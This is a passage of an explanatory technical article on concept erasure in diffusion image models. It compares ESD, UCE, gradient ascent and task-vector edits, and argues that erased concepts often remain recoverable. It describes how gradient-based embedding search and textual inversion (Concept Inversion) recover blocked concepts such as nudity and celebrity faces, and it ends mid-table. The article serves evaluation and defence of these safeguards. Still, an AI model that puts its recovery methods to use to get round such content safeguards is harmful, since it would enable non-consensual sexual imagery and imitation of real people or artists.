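# Suppressing or removing a concept in diffusion models: when erased concepts can be recovered

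## How image models are made to stop drawing a concept

Concept erasure edits a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen object, style, person or kind of content but still produces everything else. The chosen item is called the target concept, and the edited model is called the erased model, whether or not the concept is really gone from it. Most of the research concerns Stable Diffusion, a family of text-to-image models whose weights (the numbers that determine what the network computes) anyone can download. Researchers want to erase concepts because developers trained these models on huge, barely filtered collections of web images, which lets them imitate living artists and produce sexual images and fake pictures of real people.

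Developers can remove a concept from the training data and retrain the model, but this takes a lot of compute and may only partly remove the concept. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data without explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours. On 4,703 test prompts, a detector still found exposed body parts in 417 of the model's images, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Filtering the finished images takes very little compute, but a user who has the code can delete the filter. Editing the model's weights seems to combine the low compute of a filter with the permanence of retraining.

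Whether an erased concept can be recovered depends on whether the edit suppressed it or removed it. A suppressed concept no longer appears under ordinary prompts, but the network may still be able to draw it. Removal means the model has lost the internal features it needs to draw the concept, so no input can produce it. The way the model combines the prompt with the image explains why an edit might suppress a concept without removing it.

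### From noise to picture

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in small steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, to save computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An encoder compresses a picture into a latent, which is a smaller array of numbers, the model removes noise from the latent, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels.

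Training starts from real pictures and spoils them. In notation adapted from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, the noisy latent at step $t$ is

$$z_t = a_t z_0 + b_t\,\epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1,$$

where $z_0$ is the clean latent and $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise. As $t$ grows, $a_t$ shrinks, until almost nothing of the picture is left. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, receives the noisy latent, the step number and a caption $c$, and has to estimate the noise. Training minimises its average squared error:

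$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\big\|^2.$$

Generation runs in the opposite direction. The sampler (the procedure that applies the network repeatedly) starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, subtracts part of that estimate, and repeats, typically for tens of steps. Some samplers add a little fresh noise at each step. The broad layout settles early, before the details. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a portrait that starts as a generic outline and takes on a specific person's identity only after a turning point. Someone who runs the model on their own machine controls the starting noise and every intermediate latent as well as the prompt.

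The prompt takes a route of its own. A text encoder converts it into a text embedding, a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). Cross-attention layers, which sit at several depths of the denoising network, then bring the embedding to bear on the image:

$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \quad K = W_K\,\tau(c), \quad V = W_V\,\tau(c), \qquad \text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

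Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the image features at that depth, $\tau(c)$ is the text embedding, and $d$ sets the scale. Each location in the image has a query $Q$, which the layer compares with the key $K$ of every token. The better the match, the more of that token's value $V$ goes into the image at that location. The words therefore enter through two matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The network's other layers work on image features and never receive the text directly. They include the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another. These other layers still carry knowledge of concepts. When Gandikota and colleagues generated similar cars with and without the word "car" in the prompt, self-attention contributed to the car's features in both cases, whereas cross-attention's contribution depended on the word.

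One more device strengthens the influence of the prompt. During training, Ho and Salimans occasionally swapped the condition for an empty one, so that a single network could predict noise both with and without a prompt. At each step of generation the sampler obtains both predictions and combines them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\big], \qquad s > 1.$$

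This is classifier-free guidance. The bracket is the difference that the prompt makes, and $s$ amplifies it, which makes the images somewhat less varied. The name comes from an older technique that used a separate image classifier for the same purpose. If both predictions were exact, a step along the bracket would raise the probability that an ideal classifier labels the image as $c$. A step in the opposite direction would lower that probability, and the best-known erasure method is based on this idea.

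### Editing the weights

*Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026), a survey, describes the general form of the task using two losses, one that changes the model's response to the target concept and one that preserves its responses to everything else. Of the four basic methods, only UCE has an explicit preservation term. The others limit damage to other concepts by restricting which layers they change, making only a small edit, or stopping early.

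**Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD).** Gandikota and colleagues began with the distribution of images that they would like the edited model to have:

$$P_{\theta}(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

$\theta^*$ denotes the original weights and $\eta$ the strength of the edit. The more strongly the original model associates an image with the concept $c$, the less probable that image should become. By Bayes' rule $P(c \mid x)$ equals $P(x \mid c)P(c)/P(x)$, and $P(c)$ drops out when one takes the gradient of the logarithm with respect to $x$, which leaves

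$$\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\,\big[\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)\big].$$

Noise predictions stand in for these gradients, so the training target becomes

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\big].$$

This equation is the guidance formula with a minus sign, hence the name "negative guidance". Training needs no outside images. The edited model generates a partly denoised latent from the concept's name, and a frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in it with and without the name. Fine-tuning then moves the edited model's prediction towards the right-hand side of the equation. After training, including "Van Gogh" in a prompt steers the image away from his style.

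ESD's derivation starts from the probability of an image under no particular prompt, but the final training target corrects only the model's prediction when it is given the concept's name. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) inferred in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* that ESD may suppress the concept only when a prompt names it.

ESD has two variants, which train different weights towards the same target. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers. It suits artistic styles because it removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and leaves other painters' styles almost unchanged. ESD-u trains the layers outside cross-attention. When used to erase Van Gogh's style, it also removed features of that style from pictures in other styles, so Gandikota and colleagues recommended it for content that should disappear whatever the prompt mentions, and used it for objects. Similarly,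 a higher strength $\eta$ erases more of the target but does more damage to other images. In models trained to erase nudity, $\eta = 1$ erased 83 per cent of cases and reduced accuracy on object images by 7 per cent, while $\eta = 10$ erased 92 per cent and reduced accuracy by 34 per cent.

**Unified Concept Editing (UCE).** This method does away with training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, treated erasure as a problem in linear algebra. Let $e_i$ be the text embedding of an artist's name and $e_*$ that of a bland substitute such as "art". The edit should make the matrix respond to the name as it used to respond to the substitute, so the desired output is $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}} e_*$. With a set $E$ of concepts to erase and a set $P$ to preserve, the new matrix minimises

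$$\sum_{e_i \in E} \big\|W e_i - v_i^*\big\|^2 + \sum_{e_j \in P} \big\|W e_j - W^{\text{old}} e_j\big\|^2.$$

It is a least-squares problem, and its exact solution fits on one line:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^* e_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}} e_j e_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} e_i e_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} e_j e_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The calculation takes less than a minute when applied to $W_K$ and $W_V$. Erasing 100 artists lowered the score for how well images match ordinary prompts only slightly, from the original model's 31.3 to 30.1, but erasing 500 lowered it to 21.1. The side effects also depend on the choice of substitute. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that using a fixed neutral substitute, as was common in earlier work, fails to account for how erasing one concept disturbs others.

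By design, UCE and ESD-x change only the cross-attention weights. If other layers hold part of what the model needs to draw a church or a brushstroke, that part remains after the edit.

**Gradient ascent** is the bluntest of the four. Ordinary training lowers the noise-prediction error on a set of images; gradient ascent takes images of the target concept and raises it. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) writes the loss as the training loss with its sign reversed:

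$$L_{GA}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\big[L_{\text{train}}(\theta; x)\big].$$

The images in $D_{\text{forget}}$ need not be real photographs. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, used 500 pictures per concept generated by the original model. A squared error has no upper limit, so this objective doesn't indicate when the concept is gone and training should stop. *ReTrack* (2025), which traces the method to work by Golatkar, Achille and Soatto in 2020, notes that the method often also destroys knowledge of the remaining data. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues kept their training runs very short for that reason.

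**The task-vector edit** gets to a similar place by a detour. One first fine-tunes the model *towards* the target concept, so that it draws the concept more readily than before. The difference between the new weights and the old is the task vector, and one subtracts a multiple of it from the original:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{erased}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} - \alpha\,\tau.$$

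Experiments with language models and image classifiers first showed that subtracting a task vector can remove what a network has learned. Networks are not linear, so no theorem guarantees this. Pham and colleagues valued the method because it does not have to depend on a name for the concept. They showed the difference using a small model of handwritten digits. For a name-dependent erasure of the digit 0, they trained the model to respond to the input "0" with one of the other nine digits. For the task-vector edit, they fine-tuned it to draw zeros whatever the input, then subtracted the resulting change in its weights. The scale of the subtraction, $\alpha$, is awkward to set because the model can still produce the concept if it is too small, and the rest of the model suffers if it is too large. They therefore tuned $\alpha$ against a varied collection of embeddings that all produce the target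 concept.

Many later methods combine these techniques. In MACE, a prominent example, Lu and colleagues first edit cross-attention in closed form so that neighbouring words in a prompt no longer carry traces of the target phrase. They then train a small add-on to the weights, called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), for each concept to weaken the attention between the image and the phrase itself. A second closed-form step merges the add-ons for up to 100 concepts at once.

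ESD and UCE date from 2023 and are still standard baselines. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses ESD-x, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses UCE. But results for ESD and UCE may not carry over to newer generators. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) reports that the published version of ESD is incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a different sampling scheme.

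### Measuring success

According to Lu and colleagues in the MACE paper, a good erasure stops both the target phrase and its synonyms from producing the concept, and does not change how the model draws unrelated concepts. Loss of quality or accuracy on those unrelated concepts is called collateral damage.

Researchers usually test an erased model by prompting it with something like "a picture of a garbage truck", generating a batch of images, and counting how many an image classifier recognises as garbage trucks. They may also, or instead, compute a CLIP score, which uses a separate model of images and captions to rate how well a picture fits a phrase. Applying the same measures to other concepts shows how much the erasure has damaged them. Classifiers are less dependable for styles, so researchers sometimes ask people to judge the images. In the ESD study, 13 participants rated, from 1 to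 5, how likely an image was to be by the same artist as five genuine works. Pictures from the unedited model averaged 3.21, and those from ESD-x averaged 1.12.

Lu and colleagues, in their 2025 comparison, put all the basic edits through the same procedure on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten objects and three art styles as targets. (They also included RECE and STEREO, two later methods that try to close off recovery in advance.)

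| Edit | What it starts from | Target concept still recognised | Other concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | names of concepts | 4.4% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | name of the concept | 3.6% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | name of the concept | 1.0% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | images of the concept | 2.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | images of the concept | 0.6% | 52.2% |

For comparison, a classifier recognised 78.2 per cent of the unedited model's pictures in the ESD paper's test on a nearly identical set of objects. By these figures, every edit succeeds, and UCE looks like the best choice because it is only a few points worse at removing the target concept and does by far the least harm to other concepts.

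Some of the results behind the averages are weak. Gandikota and colleagues found that ESD-u reduced the recognition rate for cassette players to 0.6 per cent, but the rate was only 15.6 per cent before the edit, so there was little to erase. For churches, the rate fell from 73.8 to 54.2 per cent; the edit removed the crosses but often left the building. The two automatic measures, classifier recognition and CLIP score, also don't always agree. Of the seven methods in the 2025 comparison, gradient ascent had nearly the lowest recognition rate under ordinary prompts but the highest CLIP score for the erased concept, possibly because it tends to replace the target with a similar concept. The altered image of a French horn, for example, still resembles one, but the classifier no longer recognises it.

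All of these numbers describe outputs under a handful of expected prompts, and better classifiers would not fix this main weakness. An erased model given the word "dog" typically returns a coherent picture of something else. This could happen because the features for drawing dogs are gone, or because they are intact but the word no longer leads to them. Lu and colleagues point out that a diffusion model returns a coherent picture even for a meaningless string of letters. Even very low recognition rates on ordinary prompts therefore cannot distinguish suppression from removal.

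### The claim of permanence, and three kinds of access

The abstract of the ESD paper, from March 2023, stated that the method removes concepts permanently, so that "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". The body of the paper was a little more careful (erasure "cannot be easily circumvented") but still concluded that developers could safely distribute the edited weights. The claim made some sense because the rival safeguards were filters and steering at generation time, which a user can switch off by changing the code. ESD edits the weights themselves, so it can't be switched off that way. But the experiments behind the claim relied on written prompts, which are a small part of what someone with the weights can feed to the model. Within months, *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023)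 disputed the claim for ESD, UCE and five other methods, and called such erasure "a false sense of security".

Their evidence came from a recovery test, in which a tester checks the erasure by trying to make the erased model produce the target concept. What the tester can learn from this depends on what they have access to.

When testers have only prompt access, as on a hosted service, they can enter text and see the resulting images. Filters and steering are effective here because users cannot access the code that runs them, and finding a prompt that gets past them is largely trial and error.

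A tester with gradient access has the model's weights. The tester can calculate how a small change to an input, a weight or an activation (a value that a layer computes while the model runs) would alter the output, and can use that calculation to move step by step towards the concept. The tester can also replace words with any list of numbers of the right length, which the model will accept as a text embedding. Pham and colleagues assumed this kind of access, together with knowledge of the erasure method, moderate computing power and a few example images of the target concept. They ruled out changes to the weights, because anyone can teach a model a concept again by fine-tuning it on enough pictures. The example images are supplied information, meaning knowledge of the concept that the test brings in, so some of what the model draws may come from them.

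The worry is greater when the tester has the original model as well as the erased one. Lu and colleagues ran the original model for the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and let the erased model finish the picture, so the partly denoised latent could already contain part of the erased concept. This is an unlikely attack in practice, since anyone who has the original model can simply use it, and the original Stable Diffusion is available to everyone. Erasure protects against a user with the weights only if the developer releases the edited model and withholds the original. Tests that use the original model can help show what an edit left behind, but recovering a concept this way is weaker evidence of practical danger than recovering it from the erased model alone.

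## The argument that a blocked concept stays recoverable

The case against most concept erasure is based on what an edit changes and what it leaves unchanged, and doesn't depend on any one technique for recovering a concept.

1. The edit changes what certain prompts lead to.
2. The features that draw the concept remain in the network.
3. The network is differentiable, so gradients show how to reach those features.
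4. Hence someone who can search with gradients can recover the concept.

Few people would dispute that the edit changes what the model generates for certain prompts. This description fits ESD and UCE better than gradient ascent and the task-vector edit, neither of which starts from the concept's name.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the features remain, which ordinary prompts can't settle. Researchers usually support this claim by recovering the concept and inferring that the features were still there, which is reasoning backwards from the argument's conclusion to its premise. Recovery is also imperfect evidence because the input used to recover the concept may supply the missing information. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in a recovery test of their own in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* A model that can draw fur, paws and snouts might assemble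 a dog from a detailed enough input even if it has kept nothing specific to dogs.

Gradients make the search systematic. Let $e$ be an input that the searcher controls, such as a text embedding, and let $L(e)$ measure how far the output is from the concept. The searcher repeats the step

$$e \leftarrow e - \lambda \nabla_e L(e),$$

where $\lambda$ is a small step size. Each step uses only the slope at the current input, so the search can stall, and it must fail if no input leads to the concept. The argument therefore needs one more premise, which its proponents rarely state: some input within the searcher's reach still leads to the surviving features. The algebra of one common edit nearly guarantees this. For other edits it takes an experiment to find out.

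### Listed prompts and every input

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, write down what erasure methods typically enforce. Let $\mathcal{X}_{\text{target}}$ be the images that show the concept and $\mathcal{C}_{\text{target}}$ the prompts that the edit deals with. The edit aims for

$$p_\theta(x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{target}} \mid c) = 0 \quad \text{for all } c \in \mathcal{C}_{\text{target}}.$$

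Removal would need the same equation to hold for every input the model accepts, including embeddings that correspond to no words. A list of prompts has perhaps a few hundred entries, whereas embeddings fill a continuous space with hundreds of dimensions. Even within ordinary language, an edit's effect may not spread far. *AEGIS* (2026) compares a model's noise predictions before and after erasure, treating these predictions as the model's internal representation of a concept. In that paper, erasing a concept through a single prompt changed the predictions a lot for one group of related prompts and only a little for another.

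Liu and Zhang derive a proposition from their condition. Suppose the equation holds for the listed prompts, but a small change to the weights and a modified prompt $c'$ together make the probability of a target image greater than zero. Then, they conclude, the concept "is not genuinely removed and can be reactivated through minor interventions".

The proposition is close to a definition. Its hypothesis is that a small change brings the concept back, and its conclusion is that a minor intervention can bring it back, so the concept was "not genuinely removed". It does not show that such a change exists for ESD, UCE or any other edit. Liu and Zhang also do not define "small". Fine-tuning on enough pictures will teach a model a concept it never had, so if "small" included that much training, the concept would count as "not genuinely removed" from any model. In a remark on the proposition, they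 infer that the underlying representations "remain intact", which does not follow from it. Their evidence for that claim comes from their fine-tuning experiments, which the section on further training covers.

Zero probability is also the wrong standard for erasure. A sampler that adds Gaussian noise at each step has some chance, however tiny, of ending up almost anywhere in latent space, so even a network that had never seen a dog could produce one. This also weakens a proof sketch by Lu and colleagues, who argue that extra noise during generation gives an erased concept a strictly positive probability of returning. They also assume that the erased model still carries weak signals of the concept at some latents, which is the point in dispute. The practical question is how probable the concept is and how much help it takes to make it likely.

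### Avoidance and destruction

Bayes' rule gives a cleaner way to separate suppression from removal. A diffusion model follows the gradient of the log-probability of an image given a prompt (the conditional score), and this gradient splits in two:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid c) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(c \mid x).$$

The image term, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, points towards images that are likely under the model without a prompt. The prompt term, $\nabla_x \log p(c \mid x)$, points towards images that match the prompt. In classifier-free guidance, the prediction without a prompt serves as the image term, and the bracketed difference serves as the prompt term.

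An edit can change either the prompt term or the image term of the score. Guidance-based avoidance changes the prompt term, so the words no longer lead to the concept, but pictures of it stay as likely as before in the model's unconditional distribution. Destruction-based removal changes the image term and makes those pictures unlikely with any prompt or none. The names come from *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, a workshop paper by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues that preceded their larger comparison. The paper describes the distinction in words and pictures, and splitting the score into the two terms makes it exact. ESD's negative guidance is avoidance, since it reverses the prompt term and keeps the image term.

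We can use invented numbers to see why ordinary prompts are not enough to distinguish avoidance from destruction. Suppose the original model draws a dog in 2 per cent of its unprompted pictures, and the word "dog" is 900 times as probable for a picture of a dog as for any other picture. By Bayes' rule, the model then draws a dog about 95 per cent of the time when the prompt is "dog". Suppose also that avoidance makes the word equally probable for all pictures, while destruction cuts the unprompted share of dogs to one in 100,000.

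| Model | Dogs with no prompt | Dogs with the word "dog" | Dogs with a new input as selective as the word used to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 95% | 95% |
| After avoidance | 2% | 2% | 95% |
| After destruction | 0.001% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

With the word "dog", avoidance and destruction both appear to work. Their results differ only when someone finds a new input that has the effect "dog" had before the edit. That input restores the concept fully after avoidance and hardly at all after destruction. Destruction is still a matter of degree, since an input about 110 times as selective as the original word would bring dogs back to half of all pictures.

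This explains why critics keep asking for deeper edits. *VisualErase* (2026), for example, concludes from earlier recovery tests that robust erasure has to eliminate the ways a model can form pictures of the target, as well as the words that trigger them. But the split describes probabilities, and the same weights compute both of its terms, so an edit aimed at one will usually disturb the other. Lu and colleagues themselves write that the dichotomy "is not absolute", because some methods resist one kind of test but fail another. A low probability also does not show that the internal features are gone, since they may survive in layers that the model no longer uses to generate the target.

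### A two-dimensional illustration

A toy version of a cross-attention edit illustrates the argument, though it leaves out nearly everything about a real network. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the concept is $c = (1,0)$, and its neutral substitute is $c^* = (0,1)$. The original matrix $W$ is the identity, so each embedding passes through unchanged, and later layers draw the concept when they receive $(1,0)$.

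A developer wants $c$ to give the output of $c^*$ but also wants to change the matrix as little as possible, and so adds a penalty on the size of the change. With a penalty weight of one ninth, the best compromise is nine tenths of the full correction:

$$W' = W - 0.9\,(Wc - Wc^*)\,c^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The concept's embedding now yields $(0.1, 0.9)$, which is nearly the substitute. By the usual test the erasure has worked. Yet the input $(10, -9)$ yields

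$$W'\begin{pmatrix}10\\-9\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 9-9\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

exactly the old output. No word need correspond to $(10,-9)$, and nobody would guess it, but gradient descent finds it. Starting from $c$ with a step size of 1, the search covers 99 per cent of the distance in a little over 800 steps.

With 1.0 in place of 0.9, the matrix becomes

$$W'' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

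and its first output is zero whatever goes in. No embedding can produce $(1,0)$, and a search with perfect gradients ends at $(0,0)$. The later layers are untouched, however, and would still draw the concept if someone wrote $(1,0)$ directly into the activations. A failed search over inputs therefore does not show that the features are gone.

In *TRACE*, Carter (2025) applies this kind of update to each cross-attention matrix, scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 that he tunes on a validation set. He proves that applying the full correction in every layer makes the model respond to any prompt containing the word as the original model would if a neutral word replaced it, and he calls the concept "perfectly erased". But the theorem covers only prompts that contain the word, and it doesn't account for the text encoder, which mixes traces of each word into the embeddings of its neighbours. Carter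 acknowledges that the matrix edit may fail on complex prompts, and he follows it with fine-tuning.

For UCE the toy result carries over almost exactly. Because UCE sets its desired outputs with the old matrix, its closed-form solution factors into

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{old}} M, \qquad M = \Big(\sum_{E} e_* e_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} e_j e_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} e_i e_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} e_j e_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

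$M$ is built only from text embeddings, so it is the same for the keys and values of every layer. The edit is therefore equivalent to passing each embedding through $M$ and then running the original model. If $M$ has an inverse, giving the edited model $M^{-1}e$ produces what the original model produced from $e$. $M$ will nearly always have an inverse when the preserved embeddings span the whole space, but it may not when they don't. In the toy example, preserving $c^*$ alone produces $W''$, which prevents this kind of recovery. Protecting many other concepts therefore tends to keep the erased one recoverable, at least for someone who can feed the model arbitrary embeddings.

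### Guarantees from mutual information

Some researchers claim to have a proof that gets around this argument. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable tells you about another and equals zero when the two are independent. They argue that if the concept and the image share no information, nothing is left to recover.

Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, make the boldest version of this claim for a method called SCORE. Let $C$ be 1 if a prompt contains the target concept and 0 if it doesn't, and let $X$ be the generated image. SCORE trains a second network, the discriminator, to guess $C$ from $X$, and trains the image model to defeat it. If the discriminator can do no better than chance, then

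$$P(X \mid C=1) = P(X \mid C=0), \qquad \text{so } I(C;X) = 0.$$

Fu and colleagues conclude that "even under adversarial probing, erased concepts cannot be reconstructed".

$C$ describes the prompt, so the equation requires only that prompts with the concept give the same pictures as prompts without it. After avoidance in the table above, dogs appear in 2 per cent of pictures whether or not the prompt contains the word "dog". The word and the picture therefore share no information, even though the model can still draw dogs.

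Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encounter the same difficulty with a different method in *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information*. They want $p(y \mid x)$, the probability that an ideal classifier detects the concept $y$ in a generated image $x$, to approach zero. By Bayes' rule, this means shrinking $p(x \mid y)/p(x)$. They treat the logarithm of this ratio as mutual information and estimate it from the difference between the original model's noise predictions with and without the concept's name. They choose the original model's own distribution $p(x)$ as the end point because it is closest to the model they started with. But there the ratio is 1, so $p(y \mid x)$ equals $p(y)$, the concept's ordinary frequency, rather than zero. The choice suits their main aim, which is to protect other images. In terms of the split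 score, it flattens the prompt term and deliberately leaves the image term unchanged.

The argument has a larger gap in how it treats inputs. Mutual information is an average over some distribution of prompts, so an input that the distribution never produces doesn't affect it. Fu and colleagues offer a lemma that zero information on ordinary prompts implies zero information on adversarial ones, arguing that the outputs come "from the same model distribution". But this assumes what they need to prove. The image depends on the whole input, while $C$ records only one fact about that input, and an adversary looks for precisely the inputs that behave unlike the rest. In the toy example, training on $c$ and $c^*$ would never have included $(10,-9)$.

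The paper's theorem about persistent attackers has a similar flaw. It bounds the chance that an attacker "extracts" $C$ from the model's outputs. But $C$ is whether the prompt contained the concept, which the attacker already knows because they wrote the prompt. The attacker wants a picture of the concept, and more attempts make getting one more likely.

One of the bounds is simply wrong. For a discriminator with error rate $e^*$, Fu and colleagues state that

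$$I(C;X) \le \log\frac{1}{1-2e^*},$$

and say that leakage vanishes as $e^*$ approaches one half. The right-hand side goes to infinity there. At $e^*=0$, where the discriminator is always right and the information is at its greatest, the bound is zero. This mistake is repairable, because for equally common values of $C$ a correct bound is $(1-2e^*)\log 2$, which does vanish at one half. The repaired bound still covers only the prompts in the average.

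The assumption that concepts are disentangled is harder to repair. Fu and colleagues claim that an erased concept cannot come back in combination with another, as in "dog in Van Gogh style", "provided concepts are disentangled". Suppose a model draws a dog only when a prompt contains exactly one of the words "dog" and "Van Gogh", and each word appears in half of all prompts, independently of the other. Dogs then appear half the time whether or not either given word is present, so neither word alone gives any information about whether the picture shows a dog, but the two together determine it. If "disentangled" means only that the words occur independently, this example contradicts the claim about combinations. It also contradicts a further theorem, that erasing several concepts one by one erases them jointly. Excluding such cases requires assuming that the words don't interact in their effect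 on the image, which is most of what the theorem was supposed to prove.

There is little reason to accept that assumption for image models. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) traces collateral damage to structure that a target concept shares with concepts the developer wants to keep. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), which deals with learned representations in general, warns that erasing a concept perfectly may remove other information too. In discussing side effects, Fu and colleagues say "dog" is hard to erase cleanly because it is entangled with pets, animals and the outdoors.

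SCORE still performs well against prompts. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, adversarial rewording brought the concept back in 2.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 25.7 per cent for MACE. However, these results don't show how SCORE would hold up against an attacker who searches using gradients, and it changes only the 5 per cent of weights that matter most to its loss. Fu and colleagues also list as a limitation that robustness "is not absolute", which is hard to reconcile with the theorems.

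### If the user never has the weights

The strongest objection is that the argument is correct but doesn't apply to hosted models, whose users can only enter prompts. They can't compute gradients, and they can't enter $(10,-9)$ unless some string of words happens to produce it. The company that runs the model can also filter the finished pictures, limit the number of attempts and close accounts. The features may then remain in the network without anyone being able to use them, and suppression plus filters may be enough.

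A blocked concept is probably harder to recover when users can only type prompts into a model on a server. Lu and colleagues found that searching for an embedding was their most effective attack, and they attributed its success to access to the weights, example images and the freedom to use embeddings that match no words. A text box offers none of these. Guarantees about prompts are also more useful on a server. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) describes a method that subtracts the concept from each prompt's embedding before generation. A theorem in the paper bounds how much of the concept remains, given assumptions about how embeddings combine and how smoothly the model responds to them. Like a filter, the subtraction protects a model only if users can't change its code.

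The reply depends on how much the service exposes. If users can upload a picture and repaint part of it, they can supply visual context, which Lu and colleagues used in one of their gradient-free recovery tests. A user might also search for a prompt on an open model and enter it into the closed one, which could work if the two models respond similarly.

How much is "enough" depends on volume and on what is at stake. If SCORE's erasure fails on 2.3 per cent of adversarial attempts, a filter misses one bad picture in twenty, and the two failures are independent, about one attempt in 870 succeeds. That rate may be tolerable for a painter's style and intolerable for sexual images of a real person. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a strange picture that gets past the erasure may also be one the filter hasn't learned to recognise. The reply also fails once outsiders have the weights,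 as they do for Stable Diffusion.

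## Tests that search for prompts and embeddings

Someone who has an erased model's weights can use gradients to find inputs that still produce the concept. The first widely used method for this, textual inversion, came from a different line of work. Gal and colleagues designed it to let people give an image generator a new "word" for something of their own, such as a particular toy, using a few photographs and without changing the model. The same procedure can be run on an erased model to test whether the concept can be recovered.

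### Textual inversion as a test

The tester collects a few pictures of the target concept, freezes every weight in the erased model, and puts a made-up word in a caption where the concept's name would normally go. The only thing that can change is the word's embedding, $v$. At each step the tester adds random noise to one of the pictures, has the erased model estimate that noise with the caption as its prompt, and adjusts $v$ to make the estimate better:

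$$v_* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c(v), t)\big\|^2,$$

where $c(v)$ is the caption containing the made-up word. This is the loss that trained the model in the first place. Training holds the captions fixed and adjusts the weights, while inversion holds the weights fixed and adjusts one word of the caption. A low error means that the model, given $v_*$, expects pictures like the examples. The tester then generates new images from fresh noise with the made-up word in the prompt, and counts how many show the concept.

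In the algebraic argument for UCE, the user could feed any numbers directly into cross-attention. Textual inversion is more restricted because it searches only for $v$, which has 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the text encoder mixes $v$ with the rest of the caption before cross-attention. Inversion can therefore fail even when some input would recover the concept.

### Concept Inversion

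In the 2023 study that disputed ESD's claim of permanence, Pham and colleagues applied this idea to seven erasure methods and called the test Concept Inversion. Besides ESD and UCE, they tested three other methods that edit the weights. Selective Amnesia trains the model to produce stand-in images when given the concept's name, and penalises changes to weights that matter for everything else. Forget-Me-Not weakens the image's attention to the concept's words. Ablating Concepts overwrites the concept with a chosen stand-in. For objects, all three used a kangaroo as the stand-in. The last two methods, Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), leave the weights alone and steer each denoising step away from the concept.

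Standard textual inversion worked on the five weight edits but not on the two steering methods, Negative Prompt and SLD, because the steering cancels what the new word contributes. For Negative Prompt, Pham and colleagues instead searched for an embedding whose prediction, after steering, matches what ordinary guidance would predict from the concept's real name. SLD needed a further adjustment because its correction at each step depends on the earlier corrections. Storing all of them takes too much memory, so the search used a sample of spaced-out steps. Both adjusted searches use the unedited model's prediction for the name as their target, which is possible only because these methods leave the weights unchanged.

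The example pictures came from Google Images, with 30 for each object, 25 for each face and six for each style. A classifier checked 500 generated pictures for each object, and a celebrity detector checked 500 for each of two film actors' faces. The table gives average recognition rates. The unedited model scored 77.9 per cent on objects and 90.9 per cent on faces when prompted by name.

| Method | Objects, by name | Objects, by learned embedding | Faces, by name | Faces, by learned embedding |
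|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% | 0.4% | 60.7% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 62.3% |
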